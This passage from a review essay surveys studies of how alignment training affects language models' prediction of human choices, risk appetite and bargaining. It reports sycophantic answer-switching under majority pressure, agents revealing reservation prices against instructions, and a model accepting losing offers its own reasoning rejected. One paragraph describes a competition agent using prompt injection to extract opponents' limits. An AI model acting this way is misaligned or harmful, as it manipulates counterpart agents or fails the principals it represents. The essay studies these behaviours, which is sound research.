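The 120 pairs and four games allowed 480 comparisons, but two filters cut them to 235. Both models in a pair had to put an average of at least 80% of their probability on permitted words, and at least one had to reach a correlation of 0.3. Price negotiation lost the most, with 26 pairs left. Base models still win without any filter, by 380 to 100 overall and 94 to 26 in price negotiation, though the filters make the result look more lopsided.

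Even the base models are modest predictors, and none reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining. But the gap between a base model and its aligned version can be wide. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.39 in bargaining and the aligned version scored −0.27, so the aligned model tended to predict acceptance where people refused. The median gap in bargaining also grew with model size, from 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more.

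The reported probability of such a lopsided count arising by chance is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. That calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, but they aren't, because some pairs share an aligned model and Alibaba's Qwen models supply 97 of the 235. Base models also won most comparisons in each of the other large families, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on Qwen.

Prompt format could have explained the result, because the main test gave base models plain text and aligned models their chat template. But base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both got plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both got the chat template, about half the original ratio of 9.7 to 1. Rewording the instructions had even less effect. Across ten wordings, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and price negotiation. They won 100 to 6 when the prompt described someone seeking personal gain,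 and 98 to 4 when it described someone who values fairness.

### Where the aligned models predict better

In the first round of bargaining, before the players have any history, aligned models won 61 to 32. They also led in the first round of price negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), but chance could explain those margins. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in price negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

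Aligned models were also better at predicting choices between two lotteries, which involve no opponent. They won 62 of 90 comparisons, and for Llama 3.1 8B the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.67 with alignment. In matrix games played only once, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart report 57 wins for aligned models and 14 for base models. This last result is hard to interpret because their model-by-model listing for these games gives correlations between −0.13 and 0.16, so hardly any model of either kind predicted people's choices at all.

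They conclude that alignment teaches models how people ought to behave but weakens what the models have learned about how people actually behave. Raters approve of fair and cooperative replies, so RLHF lowers the probability of bluffing and revenge. This matters little in a first round but a lot once someone has a grievance. The aligned models' wins on lotteries are evidence against the simpler explanation that alignment training just damages the model.

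The contrast between rounds may also come from selection. A bargaining game reaches a second round only if someone refused the first offer, so the later decisions come from a different mix of offers and people. This could account for part of the much larger reversal in bargaining, but it can't explain the persuasion result, because that game continues whatever the buyer decides.

### What an aligned negotiator might misjudge

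A model that predicts people's choices well may not bargain well. As Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart note, a model that played the game-theoretic equilibrium perfectly would predict real people badly. A model could also correctly predict a refusal and concede anyway. Their counts therefore don't directly measure success in winning deals.

Still, a negotiator needs some idea of whether the other side will accept an offer. Suppose the seller of our kilogram of rice, who could get $1.00 elsewhere, has annoyed the buyer by opening at $1.95. The buyer would now accept $1.80 with probability 0.2 and $1.60 with probability 0.7, and another refusal would end the talks. Asking $1.60 earns the seller 42 cents on average, and asking $1.80 earns 16 cents. An agent that ignores the buyer's resentment might reason that both prices beat the buyer's alternative of $2.00 and put the probability of acceptance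 at 0.9 for either. It would then expect to earn 72 cents by asking $1.80 and 54 cents by asking $1.60, so it would ask $1.80 and earn 26 cents less on average by being too tough.

An agent that overestimated the resentment would make the opposite mistake and ask for too little. The correlations can't show which mistake alignment causes, because adding 0.2 to every predicted probability would leave them unchanged. But they suggest that aligned models are worse at telling which offers a counterpart with a grievance will refuse. It is unclear whether this applies to working agents, since an agent can reason at length before it makes an offer, and this test used only a single next word.

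The low correlations of aligned models under the standard prompt could also mean that they would accept and refuse different offers than people do. That prompt put the model in the person's position and had it complete the decision, without asking what a human would do. But base models still won by 105 to 3 when the prompt asked for a prediction, so misunderstanding the task can't be the whole explanation.

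### Alignment and appetite for risk

A bargainer who fears a breakdown settles for less, so a change in risk preferences could affect prices even if the model reads its opponent perfectly. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) report in *AI as Decision-Maker*, first circulated in 2024 as *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, that alignment makes models more cautious. Across the 50 models in the December 2025 version, safer models tended to be more risk-averse, but safety ranking explained only about 9% of the variation in risk ranking.

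To test for cause and effect, they fine-tuned three versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, each on about 60 question-and-answer pairs about harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty, and a fourth on all 178 pairs. The starting model, which they call the base model, was already a chat model, and the added training was supervised fine-tuning without RLHF. Each version then answered several standard questions about risk 100 times.

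| Average answer | Before | After training on all 178 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Dollars out of $10 staked on a gamble | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Choice among six investments, 1 the safest | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Allocation to a share index over bonds, from 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

The original model sometimes gave risk-neutral or risk-loving answers when asked directly about its attitude to risk, but none of the four fine-tuned versions ever did. Training on any one of the three principles also improved the model's answers on the other two, so their effects are hard to separate.

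Ouyang and colleagues did not study bargaining, but the gamble gives a rough way to translate their result into a price. It had a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times as much. Suppose that the model values its final wealth w as wᵃ. The best stake s out of $10 then satisfies

((10 + 2.5s) / (10 − s))^(1 − a) = (0.33 × 2.5) / 0.67

A stake of $5.65 implies a ≈ 0.88, and a stake of $1.05 implies a ≈ 0.40. In Nash's model, a party with this kind of utility gets a/(1 + a) of the surplus when bargaining with a risk-neutral counterpart, so its share would drop from 0.47 to 0.28, and the rice would sell for $1.28 instead of $1.47.

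There are good reasons to doubt that 19-cent loss. With $100 to stake instead of $10, the fully fine-tuned model staked nothing. An agent with this utility function would have staked about a tenth of the money, as it did with $10. The wording of the question may partly explain this. If a winner gets the stake back on top of a prize of 2.5 times the stake, each dollar staked gains 15.5 cents on average. But if the prize already includes the stake, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average, so staking nothing is the right answer.

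Ouyang and colleagues also argue that the caution persists when a prompt tells the model to love risk. In choosing between shares and bonds, the fully fine-tuned model scored 3.92 when told to be risk-loving, 3.43 when told to be neutral and 3.61 when told to be risk-averse. It seems to have mostly stopped responding to the instruction rather than stayed cautious. Its score on a sentiment test also fell from 70% to 17%, so the fine-tuning may have done some damage. The version trained only on harmlessness followed instructions well. It staked $9.00 of its $10 when told to be risk-loving, more than the original model did, and 10 cents when told to be risk-averse.

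The paper's main estimate is that a 10% rise in ethics scores cuts risk appetite by 2% to 8%. It comes from five models, each tested 500 times before and after the same kind of fine-tuning. Repeating the tests makes the measurement of each model's change more precise, but there are still only five changes to compare. Mistral changed the most, and GPT-4o had little room to change because it already gave the approved answer more than 90% of the time.

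In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave two base models and their aligned "Instruct" versions a 13-question survey from financial planning, in which a higher score means more appetite for risk.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, aligned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
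| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, aligned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

The aligned versions were slightly more cautious by default, but all four models stayed in the survey's "average" band. The aligned versions also responded much more to the prompt. For Llama, the gap between the aggressive and cautious prompts was about 27 points after alignment and 10 before. Two pairs of models is a small sample, but the training they compare is closer to ordinary commercial alignment than training on 178 extra examples is. The results suggest that a principal who wants a bold negotiator can get much of that boldness by asking for it in the prompt.

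Further training can also set a model's risk preferences deliberately. To test whether an agent can take on its principal's preferences, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned the aligned Llama 3.1 8B toward two levels of risk aversion, one of them close to neutral, and recovered both precisely from choices the model had not seen in training. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), training one model on risk-seeking text raised its score on risk-seeking questions from 0.51 to 0.80 and lowered its score on risk-averse questions from 0.53 to 0.19. Caution therefore seems to come from what the training text rewards or describes, which developers can change.

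### Base models give way too

Base models may already be sycophantic before RLHF, although RLHF gets much of the blame. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions after showing them answers from three other models, which all argued for the same wrong option. They counted how often this made a model abandon the right answer. To keep the comparison fair, they used only questions that both the base and the aligned version answered correctly, with a probability above 0.8, without this pressure. The prompt ended partway through a sentence giving the answer, so a base model only had to supply a letter.

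The study tested base and aligned models from four families under three kinds of pressure. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the base model gave way at least as often as the aligned one. The clearest difference was in Qwen when the wrong answers were presented as the model's own earlier replies. The base version switched answers on 92.0% of questions and the aligned version on 37.9%. Both exceptions involved Mistral, whose base version still switched on 58% and 96% of questions.

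This is good evidence that a model can give in to a confident majority without any RLHF. After three speakers have answered "A", another "A" is a likely continuation of the text. But RLHF may still make models more likely to give in, because the aligned versions had also been through supervised fine-tuning. If fine-tuning cut the rate from 90% to 30% and RLHF then raised it to 40%, the aligned model would still give in less often than the base model. That pattern would also fit the theory of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, in which RLHF amplifies a tendency that the starting model already has.

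The experiment also bears on where a negotiation program should put the counterpart's messages. On factual questions, moving the wrong answers out of the user's turn made the model switch answers more often, the opposite of what we would expect if models deferred mainly to the user. The aligned Llama 3.1 8B switched on 75.75% of questions when the wrong answers came in the user's turn and on 98.0% when they came as a software tool's output. When three voices gave the wrong answer and one gave the right answer, it switched on 12.75% of questions if the answers came in the user's turn and on 60.25% if they appeared as its own earlier replies.

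When just one of the three other models dissented and argued for the right answer, the rate in the user's turn fell from 75.75% to 5.25%. A negotiation program could try something similar by restating the principal's limit before every reply. Bargaining differs from answering trivia questions, though, because a concession on price can be a mistake or a sensible move, while a trivia question has a right answer that the model already knows.

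### Why nobody has the payoff figures

*Coopshift* (2026) comes closest to a before-and-after test of play. It uses 21 checkpoints from seven lines of open models, with each line tested as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after a final stage of preference training or reinforcement learning. In one line, Tülu 3, the final stage is DPO. Unlike the studies above, this design can separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of later training. But its main measure is how often a model takes the cooperative action, and a model can cooperate more without earning more. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that keeps cooperating with a defector scores high on cooperation and gets the worst payoff in the game.

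*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) compares differently aligned versions of one model on resolving conflicts between values. The version aligned on its own did worse than the starting model. The version trained by deliberating with another agent did better and needed 21% to 25% fewer rounds. The agents had no surplus to divide, and a judge compared the quality of their resolutions. Even so, the results show that two ways of pursuing the same alignment goal can have opposite effects on negotiating performance.

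*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026), and work by Liu and colleagues report payoffs before and after training. In all three, the models were trained on the games themselves, so the gains don't measure the effect of general alignment.

One reason for the gap is that base models are hard to run as negotiators. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart needed only one word per decision, but even that took a rigid format. When they ended the prompt with something looser, such as "Answer:", instead of a line of code, the probability that base models assigned to the permitted words fell from about 90% to below 10%. In a full negotiation, the model has to follow the format every turn, which Bergemann and colleagues list among the particular difficulties of training models to negotiate. A model that got the format right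 90% of the time would complete only about 35% of ten-turn negotiations without a formatting error, even if it offered good prices.

Researchers could avoid this problem by having both versions choose from a fixed menu at each turn: accept, walk away, or name one of ten prices. They could draw each choice from the model's next-word probabilities, much as Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart did for predictions. That would show whether alignment changes the prices a model asks for and accepts, but it would leave out everything a negotiator does with words.

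## How aligned chat models bargain in controlled games

Many studies have tested how finished chat models bargain, though none includes a base model for comparison. Researchers have had the models trade chips, haggle over houses and cars, and bid in small auctions, under rules that fix what each side wants and knows. If alignment makes models soft, they should settle early, concede more than they need to and fail to use their advantages. The older models mostly do this. Several of the newest do nearly the opposite, and in some markets they demand so much that profitable trades fail.

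### Generous offers

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, then replayed the same games with language models. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1.00 for chips of any other colour. The players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, nine offers in all, without talking to each other. The human players could earn their gains as a bonus.

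In the three-colour version, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62% of the largest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off, and groups of people achieved 59%. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42–45% across the versions. Bayesian programs written for the game did best, at 74–80%. They assign a probability to every value the other players might hold, and discard the values that an acceptance or refusal rules out.

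People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People mostly asked for about as many chips as they offered. The Bayesian programs asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes as many as five chips for one, and the other copies usually accepted. Many of these offers would have brought the proposer little gain or a loss.

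This generosity could still have reduced the earnings of the player making the offer, despite the similar totals. Suppose one player values blue chips at 20 cents, another values them at 90 cents, and everyone values green chips at 50 cents. If the first sells five blue chips for five green ones, it gains $1.50 and the buyer gains $2.00. If it asks for only two green chips, it gains nothing and the buyer gains $3.50. The group gains $3.50 either way. The models' totals come from self-play, so whatever one player gave up in a soft offer went to another and stayed in the total. The same offers could have earned the models less against people or the Bayesian programs, but Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups.

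It isn't clear that the models were being generous. An agent that gives five green chips for one red chip loses at least $1.50, since the red chip is worth at most $1.00, and a person who made that trade would seem confused rather than kind. Having the models draft several offers and choose among them made little difference. The models are also old, as both versions date from May 2024. Qian and colleagues tried two newer ones, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but neither could reliably propose a valid trade.

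Deals that look fair can also waste value. Albayaydh and Zhao had pairs of Llama agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite preferences. Giving each agent all of the good it prefers yields 400 points in total, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. In free conversation, the two models tested averaged 75.3% and 76.1% of the maximum in completed deals, about the same as an even split. But the agents were instructed only to find a division that both sides found acceptable, and an even split meets that requirement.

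### When models give ground

A bargainer can also be soft in how it times its concessions. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models bargain with copies of themselves over a house. The seller's reservation price was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000. The researchers compared the results with earlier data from people who had bargained over the same house. To each side's offers they fitted an S-shaped curve,

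y = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

where x is the round and y is the price offered. The parameter a measures how quickly the offers move, b is half the distance they cover, c sets when they move, and d is the price at the middle of the curve, which the researchers treat as the anchor.

They derive two measures from the curve. Burstiness is the product of a and b, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it is high for a bargainer who gives a lot of ground at once. The concession-rigidity index is

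CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

where T is the number of rounds. The steep part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|a| rounds, so the index is the share of the talks during which a bargainer hardly moves. With a = 1 and five rounds, it is 0.74.

Human buyers averaged 0.64 on this index and human sellers 0.72, so they mostly held firm and then moved in a short burst. GPT-4.1-mini scored just 0.008 as a buyer. The prices suggest it had little need to concede, because its offers centred on $225,000 and the median price it paid was also $225,000, the lowest the seller could accept. At that price, the copy playing the seller gave up the whole surplus. Shah and colleagues instead interpret the buyer's low score as over-compliance. The index is fragile because the talks lasted only five or six rounds and the curve has four parameters to fit.

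People typically settled at $230,000, the even split. GPT-4o-mini sold at $225,000, o4-mini at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500. Several models revealed their reservation price early when selling, against their instructions. So in this experiment the models were weak bargainers as sellers, though the same model was successful as a buyer.

Shah and colleagues then strengthened one side's bargaining position by giving it a good outside option and little time pressure. The table shows the median price when the prompt also described the house and its neighbourhood.

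| Model | Seller has the upper hand | Buyer has the upper hand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 |

Only GPT-4.1-mini's price moved in favor of the side with the advantage. With o4-mini, the buyer paid $8,700 more when it held the advantage. Many of the models opened at the extremes of the range whatever their position, with weak sellers starting near $235,000 and strong buyers at or below $225,000. Shah and colleagues conclude that models concede more when strong and less when weak. Their clearest case is o4-mini, whose burstiness as a buyer was highest when it had the advantage. GPT-4.1-nano is an exception, since without the description of the house its burstiness was 0.73 when it was weak and 0.26 when it was strong.

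Removing the description also changed o4-mini's price with a strong buyer from $235,000 to $225,000, although the buyer's bargaining position was the same. This looks more like the lack of a stable strategy than a tendency to please, which alone would probably not move the price from one end of the range to the other because of details about the neighbourhood.

### Knowing what the other side wants

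A negotiator can get a better deal by learning the other side's priorities, but only if it asks for something in return for satisfying them. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They had copies of Qwen3-235B, a large open reasoning model, negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The scores below run from 0 (a party's walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal deal).

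| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Failed talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both sides | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

With 100 negotiations per condition, telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's result by 0.069, which is more than three standard errors from zero. The seller's result fell by 0.044, which could be chance, but the seller got no visible benefit from the information.

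The model had understood the information, since its written reasoning, logged at every turn, usually named the other side's top priorities correctly by the middle of the talks. To find out what went wrong after that, Cosentino and colleagues checked whether an agent that conceded on one term also gained on the terms that mattered most to it. On average it gained nothing or lost a little. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

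In the rice example, a seller who learns how much the buyer wants delivery should offer it and ask for perhaps 30 cents more. The car sellers tended to make such concessions for free. When they gave up their preferred vehicle model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead. The first price mentioned predicted the final price far better than how much either side cared about price did.

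When a template made agents name something to give and something to ask for before every offer, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20% among informed agents, and the deals came no closer to the best available. The two sides' proposals often didn't fit together, even though each proposal made sense by itself.

Newer models have also benefited from knowing more than the other side in simpler games. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, while varying what each side knew about the other. In one game, a seller named a price and a buyer could only accept or refuse. Telling the seller the buyer's exact limit raised the seller's average gain for all ten models, compared with telling both sides only that a profitable deal existed. In auctions with four of the models, giving exact information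 only to sellers raised their share of the gains, and giving it only to buyers lowered that share.

A seller who knows the buyer's price limit only has to ask for slightly less than it, while using a list of priorities across ten terms takes a series of linked trades. That difference could explain why information helped in these games and not in the car sale, but so could the newer models and the more precise information. Even in the simple game, when the buyer made the only offer, telling the seller the buyer's limit left the seller's gain unchanged or lower for nine of the ten models.

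### Demanding too much

The auctions show what can happen when no agent concedes readily. Three buyers and three sellers each submit one sealed price. The rules match the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Each matched pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price, and trading stops at the first pair whose bid is too low. In one version, the agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In the other, they also knew everyone's exact values and costs.

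| Share of possible gains achieved | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Gains fell for nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash. The matching worked almost perfectly in both versions, so nearly all the loss came from matched pairs whose prices didn't meet. Given exact values, sellers in every model set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers in every model but Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. Gains also fell when Erdogan and colleagues mixed models, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points across the six combinations they tried.

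Suppose our rice seller and buyer know each other's limits and must each write down one price without talking. If the seller writes $1.80 and the buyer $1.20, they lose the whole dollar of surplus, even though each price would have been a good choice against a more timid opponent. Any price between $1.00 and $2.00 would work if both expected it. If both habitually split the difference, they would trade, so a little of the fairness that people associate with aligned models would help in this kind of market.

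Efficiency doesn't fall in every kind of bargaining. In a game where two agents swapped two kinds of goods, learning the other's exact values instead of only its ranking cut GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%, but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of goods, where good trades are harder to find, exact values helped nine of the ten models. When GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell, its agents also bargained harder. In markets where the second agent had more room to profit at the other's expense, counteroffers that helped the proposer but shrank the total gains rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent gained 11 percentage points and the first lost 22.5.

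Some of these models also seemed to plan for a deadline. In a six-message price negotiation, the last message can only accept or refuse, so whoever opens makes the final offer in the fifth message. If each side knows the other's limit, a purely self-interested responder will then accept a few cents rather than nothing, so the opener can hold out for almost everything. Grok 4.7 came close to this prediction. As a seller, it took 98.7% of the surplus when it opened and 17.4% when the buyer did. When GPT-5.1 knew the exact limits, it waited until its final offer in 17 of 30 negotiations and raised its demand in 13 of those 17. When it knew only that a deal was possible, it waited in 5 of 30 and raised its demand in 2 of those 5. The comparison is imperfect because the information also affects which talks last that long. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, divided the surplus fairly evenly in six-message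 talks.

The prompts may explain much of the difference from the chip game. Qian and colleagues gave their models simple prompts adapted from the rules for people. In their swapping game, Erdogan and colleagues instructed the agent to treat its own utility as its "sole objective", not to stop at the first offer that helps both sides, and not to treat equal gains or quick agreement as goals. The auction agents were also told to maximise their own payoff. Newer models with such prompts bargained harder than older models with plain ones, but nobody has tested how much of the change comes from the prompt rather than the model.

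### Warm and dominant agents

The largest experiment on prompts was a competition that MIT researchers ran in February 2025 (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). They recruited 278 people from over 40 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, which then met in 180,098 negotiations over prices, rental contracts and jobs. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and interest in the other side's needs) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own). Instructions could score high on both. The researchers then estimated how each trait related to results, holding the other constant.

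With failed talks included, warmer agents claimed more value when haggling over a price and earned more points in negotiations over several issues, where they also created a larger joint surplus. They did better because they closed more deals. Among completed deals over several issues, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and the difference in joint surplus was no longer statistically significant. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal but deadlocked more often. This is again the trade-off between agreement rate and surplus share, but here the friendlier agents did better overall.

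The comparison of completed deals probably overstates how much warmth worsens an agent's terms. If warm agents also close difficult negotiations that others would abandon, and those deals are worth less, the warm agents' average falls even if they get equally good terms in every easy case. Warmth also may not be the cause of these agents' success, because participants chose their own wording, and those who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. Participants also had a reason to write warm instructions, because the rankings gave credit for leaving the other side satisfied.

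Every agent in the competition negotiated against other language models. If alignment has taught those models to respond well to courtesy, warmth will work better against them than against a program with fixed rules. Warmth may also matter less when power is very unequal, according to Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, because a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side treats it.

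Earlier work had suggested that an agent's manner affects its payoff. NegotiationArena (2024) had models play ultimatum, trading and price games using different behavioural tactics. According to Shah and colleagues' summary, these tactics raised an agent's payoff by up to 20%, and Cosentino and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that aggression can change the outcome. Together with the competition, this suggests that users can partly change an aligned model's manner. A model can also be pleasant in tone without giving way on price, although people often use "agreeable" to mean both.

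### Agreeable or short-sighted?

Qian and colleagues suggest that the generous chip offers could come from instruction tuning on cooperative dialogue, passive behaviour without feedback about results, or a learned dislike of unequal outcomes, but they tested none of these causes. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that RLHF teaches agents to concede too early. A simpler explanation is that models are bad at planning across several turns. These two main explanations make different predictions. If RLHF has taught agents a habit of pleasing, that habit should appear in both roles and in single offers, and it should always worsen the agent's own result. Poor planning should produce mistakes in both directions, especially when using an advantage takes several linked moves.

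The results of the longer negotiations fit poor planning better than a tendency to please. In the house sale, prices landed at both ends of the range, and o4-mini's prices moved in the wrong direction when the buyer gained power. In the car sale, sellers moved toward their estimate of the buyer's preferences, but buyers, played by the same model, moved away from their estimate of the seller's preferences. A general tendency to please can't easily explain that difference. Assistant training might have taught models to please buyers in particular, by treating them as customers to be served, but none of these experiments tests that idea.

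Poor planning across turns can't explain every mistake, because seeing that five green chips are worth more than one red chip requires no planning. In Erdogan and colleagues' 270 price negotiations with Claude Sonnet 5, the model tried to accept a losing offer 13 times, and in 11 of those cases it recommended refusing in its own written explanation. As a buyer with a limit of $41.40, it once accepted a price of $55 while writing that it would lose $13.60 and should reject the offer. The wording reads as if the model had chosen to accept before calculating the loss. A trained tendency to say yes could cause this, but so could haste, since the researchers had set the models to use little reasoning.

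If planning is what limits the models' performance, prompts that make them plan should help, but the evidence is mixed. The agent that earned the most points in the competition's multi-issue negotiations was instructed to analyse its goals, walk-away point and opponent before it began, and to keep that analysis hidden. However, drafting several offers helped little in the chip game, as did the trade template in the car sale. The winning agent was also one design among hundreds, so other parts of its prompt may have contributed to its success.

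One weakness has a clearer connection to alignment training. Another of the competition's best agents at claiming value used prompt injection, inserting text that the opposing model would treat as an instruction, to make its opponents reveal what they were prepared to offer. Walsh attributes the vulnerability to language models being designed to follow instructions. A base model would have little instruction-following training to exploit. The agent's methods led to some of the lowest satisfaction ratings in the competition, which hurt its overall ranking.

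The experiments also differ in where they put the other side's words. Albayaydh and Zhao's sample code passes them to the model as user messages, while Erdogan and colleagues' swapping game puts them in a record of the talks, below the agent's instructions. The agents in the swapping game bargained harder, but they also used different models and had different goals.

A useful next experiment would repeat the chip game with both old and new models, testing each under Qian and colleagues' plain instructions and again under instructions to pursue only its own gain. If GPT-4o stopped giving chips away when told to be selfish, its generosity would be a default that users can override. If it kept making losing offers, poor arithmetic would be the more likely explanation. The experiment could also compare a base model with its aligned version to test whether the generosity came from alignment.

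## Whether more capable models get better deals

The newest models in the auctions and price negotiations drove harder bargains than the older models in the chip game. The obvious explanation is that they are more capable. A more capable agent might enlarge the joint surplus, take a larger share of it, or both, and which of these it does matters a great deal to its counterpart.

Suppose our rice seller and buyer would have split the $1.00 surplus evenly, and the seller then switches to a stronger agent. The new agent finds that the buyer would pay for delivery, and adding it raises the surplus to $1.30. If the seller gets 65% of that, the seller gains 84.5 cents and the buyer gains 45.5 cents, less than the 50 cents the buyer would have had before. The buyer benefits from the seller's upgrade only if the seller's share stays below about 62%.

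### Over thirty models in three games

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, looked for both effects in more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. Their agents divided up items, negotiated treaties, or took part in participatory budgeting, in which a group decides which projects to fund. They measured capability by ratings from LMArena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. On the usual rating scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes.

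More capable agents raised joint efficiency but also extracted more from weaker opponents. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current frontier models, so people today could already be using models on either side of it. The weaker party could end up worse off when the other side upgraded to a more capable model.

Calling a result exploitative requires a standard of fairness. The Princeton thesis *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) used Nash's bargaining solution for the negotiations over items and treaties, and Lindahl cost sharing for the budgeting game. Under Lindahl cost sharing, people contribute to a common project according to how much they value it. By this measure, an agent exploits the others if it gets more than the fair rule would give it.

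The results varied by game, but the two versions describe the differences differently. The thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and treaty-making, while the main difficulty in budgeting was coordinating when money was scarce. The later paper reports that outcomes in treaty bargaining were more stable across gaps in capability than outcomes in the other two games. Both can be true, since a game can give the stronger side a steady advantage that grows little as the gap widens. But the result for treaties is less settled than the two main findings.

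*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that results no longer rose steadily with capability when the agents' interests conflicted strongly. The thesis's preliminary results for groups of more than two agents suggest that a capable agent can keep its advantage, and sometimes increase it, by forming coalitions or by steering the group toward an outcome that everyone expects the others to accept.

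Giving a model more tokens to reason with did not reliably improve its bargaining. This result is useful for studying alignment because a larger reasoning budget lets a model compute more without changing its training. It also suggests that a shortage of thinking time is not the main reason some models bargain worse than others.

However, token limits can distort the results of experiments with long reasoning. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, checked 1,855 interactions among seven models against the raw transcripts. A limit of 1,024 tokens had caused some models to return empty answers, which the software had silently replaced with fixed actions. This invalidated the published strategic profile of one model, Kimi K2. A model that reasons at length is especially likely to hit such a limit, so it could look like a poor strategist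 when it had run out of tokens.

### A contract with a theoretical benchmark

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, chose a bargaining problem with a theoretical solution, whereas most bargaining experiments can only compare models with each other or with people. In their problem, a seller makes goods for $30 a unit and a buyer resells them for $60. The two have up to ten rounds to negotiate a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand will be around 80 units or around 40.

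With high demand, the best order is 80 units. Demand has a standard deviation of 10, so the buyer can expect to sell about 76 of them and take in $4,561. Production costs $2,400, so the joint surplus is $2,161. With low demand, the best order is 40 units and the joint surplus is $961.

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does as well as it can given what it has inferred about the other. In this equilibrium, a buyer who opens asks for the quantity that fits its demand, and the seller accepts. A seller who opens makes an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts at once and a low-demand buyer answers with a smaller order in the second round. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

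Liang and Xu tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, grouped as flagship, mid-tier and "baseline". The last group contains older chat models, not base models. These are the results when each model negotiated with itself:

| | Theory | Flagship | Mid-tier | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 96.8% |
| Average rounds | 1.25 | 3.25 | 2.93 | 2.75 |
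| Share of possible surplus achieved | 100% | 98.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% |
| The same, if delay is costly | 96.4% | 65.3% | 68.0% | 65.4% |
| Contracts that lose money for one side | – | 0.0% | 0.6% | 19.2% |

More capable models clearly produced a larger surplus when delay did not reduce their gains. Flagship models kept exchanging proposals until they found better terms, while older models settled sooner for worse ones. But when each extra round shrank a party's gain by 10% to 60%, the flagships lost all of their advantage. This effect of delay matters little when two programs bargain alone, but more if a person has to approve each round.

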